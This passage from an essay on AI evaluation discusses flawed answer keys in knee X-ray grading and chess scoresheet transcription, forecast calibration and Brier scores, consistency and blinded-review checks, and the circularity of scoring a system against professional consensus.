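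The choice of reference also affected whether an AI program seemed useful. Baltay and colleagues had 51 high school students grade the knees with and without its help. The students' accuracy against the public labels rose from 60.4 to 65.3 percent with help, a statistically significant gain. Their accuracy against the panel's grades, measured on the 27 knees that weren't doubtful, rose from 78.4 to 80.8 percent, which could have been chance.

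### A wrong answer key in chess

An answer key can be wrong even when the question has a definite answer. Tournament chess players write down their moves by hand. The program Zugwise converts photographs of these scoresheets into digital records, and a human operator settles doubtful readings. The right answer is whatever move the player made, however bad, so an endgame tablebase can't provide it.

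In *Zugwise*, Trippen (2026) compared the program's checked output for 45 games with an experienced transcriber's independent record of the same games. The two records were identical for 34 games and gave different moves in 13 places across the other 11. Trippen went back to the scoresheets and found that the transcriber was right in seven of those places and Zugwise in six.

In one of these games, Zugwise recorded a queen move as Qe2 and the expert recorded it as Qd2. Qe2 was correct. On d2, the queen could have been captured for several moves, and both players would have had to overlook this. Scoring Zugwise against the expert's record would have counted Qe2 as an error, and a developer who adjusted the program to avoid it would have made the program worse.

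In another game, the expert left out one move by each player. The shortened record was still a legal game, so a legality check would not have revealed the gap. A move-by-move comparison would have marked Zugwise's correct readings after the gap as a long series of errors.

An implausible move in a game record isn't always a misreading. Trippen describes a player who captured a queen and allowed checkmate as a way of resigning. A program that rejected every implausible move would have wrongly changed an accurate record.

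Trippen built the program, operated it and judged the disagreements, so an independent judge might have decided some of them differently. He also didn't check the moves on which the two records agreed, though both could be wrong. But the case of the queen has support beyond his reading of the handwriting, because two players are unlikely to overlook a free queen for several moves.

### A forecast that fails

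A backgammon program can play the same position thousands of times to see how often each side wins, but an election happens only once. If a forecaster gives a candidate a 90 percent chance and the candidate loses, the forecast was not necessarily a mistake, because forecasts of 90 percent should fail one time in ten. Calling this one a mistake because of its result alone would be outcome bias.

A long series of forecasts is easier to judge. Of 100 forecasts of 90 percent, about 10 should fail. If the events are independent, the standard deviation is

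√(100 × 0.9 × 0.1) = 3

so 7 or 13 failures would be unremarkable. Thirty failures would be nearly seven standard deviations too many, which is overwhelming evidence that the forecasts were miscalibrated, meaning that the events happened less often than the forecaster said they would.

The 30 failures would not show which forecasts were bad. We would expect 30 failures if every event had a 70 percent chance, in which case all 100 forecasts were too high. We would also expect 30 if 75 forecasts were exactly right and the other 25 events had only a 10 percent chance. In that second case, seven or eight of the failures would come from good forecasts, and two or three of the bad forecasts would come true.

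Even the evidence of miscalibration depends on independence. Forecasts for many districts in one election may all rely on the same faulty polls and fail together. If the outcomes have a correlation of 0.1 with one another, the standard deviation rises to

√(9 × (1 + 99 × 0.1)) ≈ 9.9

and 30 failures are only about two standard deviations too many.

Comparing two forecasters on one event has the same weakness as judging one forecaster on it. A common measure, the Brier score, squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If the event doesn't happen, a 90 percent forecast scores 0.81 and a rival's 60 percent forecast scores 0.36. If the true chance was 90 percent, the rival scored better only because the unlikely result occurred. Over many such events, the first forecaster would average 0.09 and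 the rival 0.18.

An evaluator can still find a mistake in a single forecast by looking at how the forecaster made it. Someone who accidentally used the polls from the previous election made a mistake even if the predicted candidate won. A reasonable use of limited information can also lead to a wrong answer. In *A Hybrid Approach for Brain-Tumor Detection and Classification from MRI Images*, a neurosurgeon reviewed 262 images that a program had misclassified. He found 83 of its answers reasonable and would probably have given the same answers himself from a single image.

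### Which checks still work?

Exact solvers don't carry over to decisions such as bail, because nobody can list all the possible outcomes or give each one a value that everyone accepts. The nearest substitute is a definitive later test, such as examining a brain tumor's tissue after surgery. But only patients who have the operation get that test, so the selective labels problem applies here too.

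Consistency checks are more useful because they don't require knowing the right answer, as the tests on forecasts and bail decisions showed. But it is hard to find a change that shouldn't affect the answer. Mirroring the board works in chess, but mirroring a chest X-ray puts the heart on the wrong side, so a program that changes its answer may be right. Giving the program the same X-ray under a different patient number would be a safer test.

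Blinded re-review also works outside games, provided that competent reviewers can agree. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) illustrates why reviewers should judge a case before seeing comments on it. Medical experts judged passages of chatbot text, then read comments about possible errors and judged the passages again. The comments often led them to change their verdict to say there was an error. Many of these changes may have been correct, because there was already some evidence of a problem in every passage, but only the first verdicts were independent of the comments.

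When reviewers see the earlier verdict from the start, they give no independent judgment to compare it with. In *RadMatch* (2026), radiologists reviewed the decisions of a program that looks for errors in radiology reports. They kept 75 of its 100 "significant error" verdicts, but we can't tell from this how many of those errors they would have found on their own.

Comparing a system's quick answer with its slower one is a good way to find cases that need attention. One of Zugwise's seven errors occurred because the operator confirmed a reading before a background search finished. A later version stops at that move and prompts the operator.

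Letting a system think longer is a less reliable way to check its decision outside games. A Go program that searches longer examines more positions that can arise under the rules. A language model that thinks longer about a defendant gets no new information about him, and may only find better arguments for its first answer. An evaluator needs similar cases with known outcomes to judge how far to trust the slower answer.

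### Is a departure from professional standards an error until someone justifies it?

When there is no exact answer, evaluators often compare a decision with what professionals would do. Some would count any departure as an error until someone justifies it. Professional standards draw on the experience of many people, and a patient who receives an unusual treatment bears the risk if it is wrong. It also seems fair to ask whoever wants to do something different to give reasons.

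Some evidence supports the presumption that a system's departure from expert judgment is an error. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* reports 86 cases in which at least five radiologists contradicted a program that looks for broken bones. The program was wrong in 76 of them, or 88 percent.

But professionals can agree and be wrong. In *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, which covers 3,902 examinations, two radiologists both missed eight brain bleeds that at least one of the programs detected. Counting the programs' disagreements with the radiologists as errors would have hidden these bleeds. Go teachers also agreed, wrongly, that early 3-3 invasions were bad.

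*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) considers using experts' consistent decisions in place of unobserved outcomes. This makes sense if the experts agree because the evidence is clear, but it preserves their errors if they agree because they all learned the same habit.

The presumption also makes it impossible for a system to score better than the professionals. Suppose professionals answer 90 percent of yes-or-no questions correctly, a system answers 95 percent correctly, and their errors are unrelated. They give the same answer

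0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 86 percent

of the time. Measured against the professionals, the system appears to be wrong on 14 percent of questions, although it is really wrong on 5 percent. A system that copied every professional error would get a perfect score.

We can use the same figures to work out who is right when the two disagree. If the system is right with probability s and the professionals with probability p, the system is right in this share of the disagreements:

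s(1 − p) / (s(1 − p) + p(1 − s))

If s is 95 percent and p is 90 percent, the share is 68 percent. If s is only 80 percent, it falls to 31 percent. Presuming that the professionals are right is therefore reasonable when the system is weaker than they are or nobody has checked its record, but misleading when the system is stronger. To find out which is stronger, evaluators need some cases where the correct answer comes from neither the system nor the professionals. A commentary on a study of animal X-rays, *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists*, criticizes the study for including the AI's own vote in the consensus used to grade it. Treating the professionals' answer as correct when comparing them with a system is circular in the same way.

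A hospital can also refuse to act on an unusual recommendation until a doctor has checked it, and record the case as unresolved in the meantime, without deciding in advance whether the doctor or the system is wrong. It should also check a sample of the cases where the two agreed, because reviewing only disagreements would miss the errors they share.
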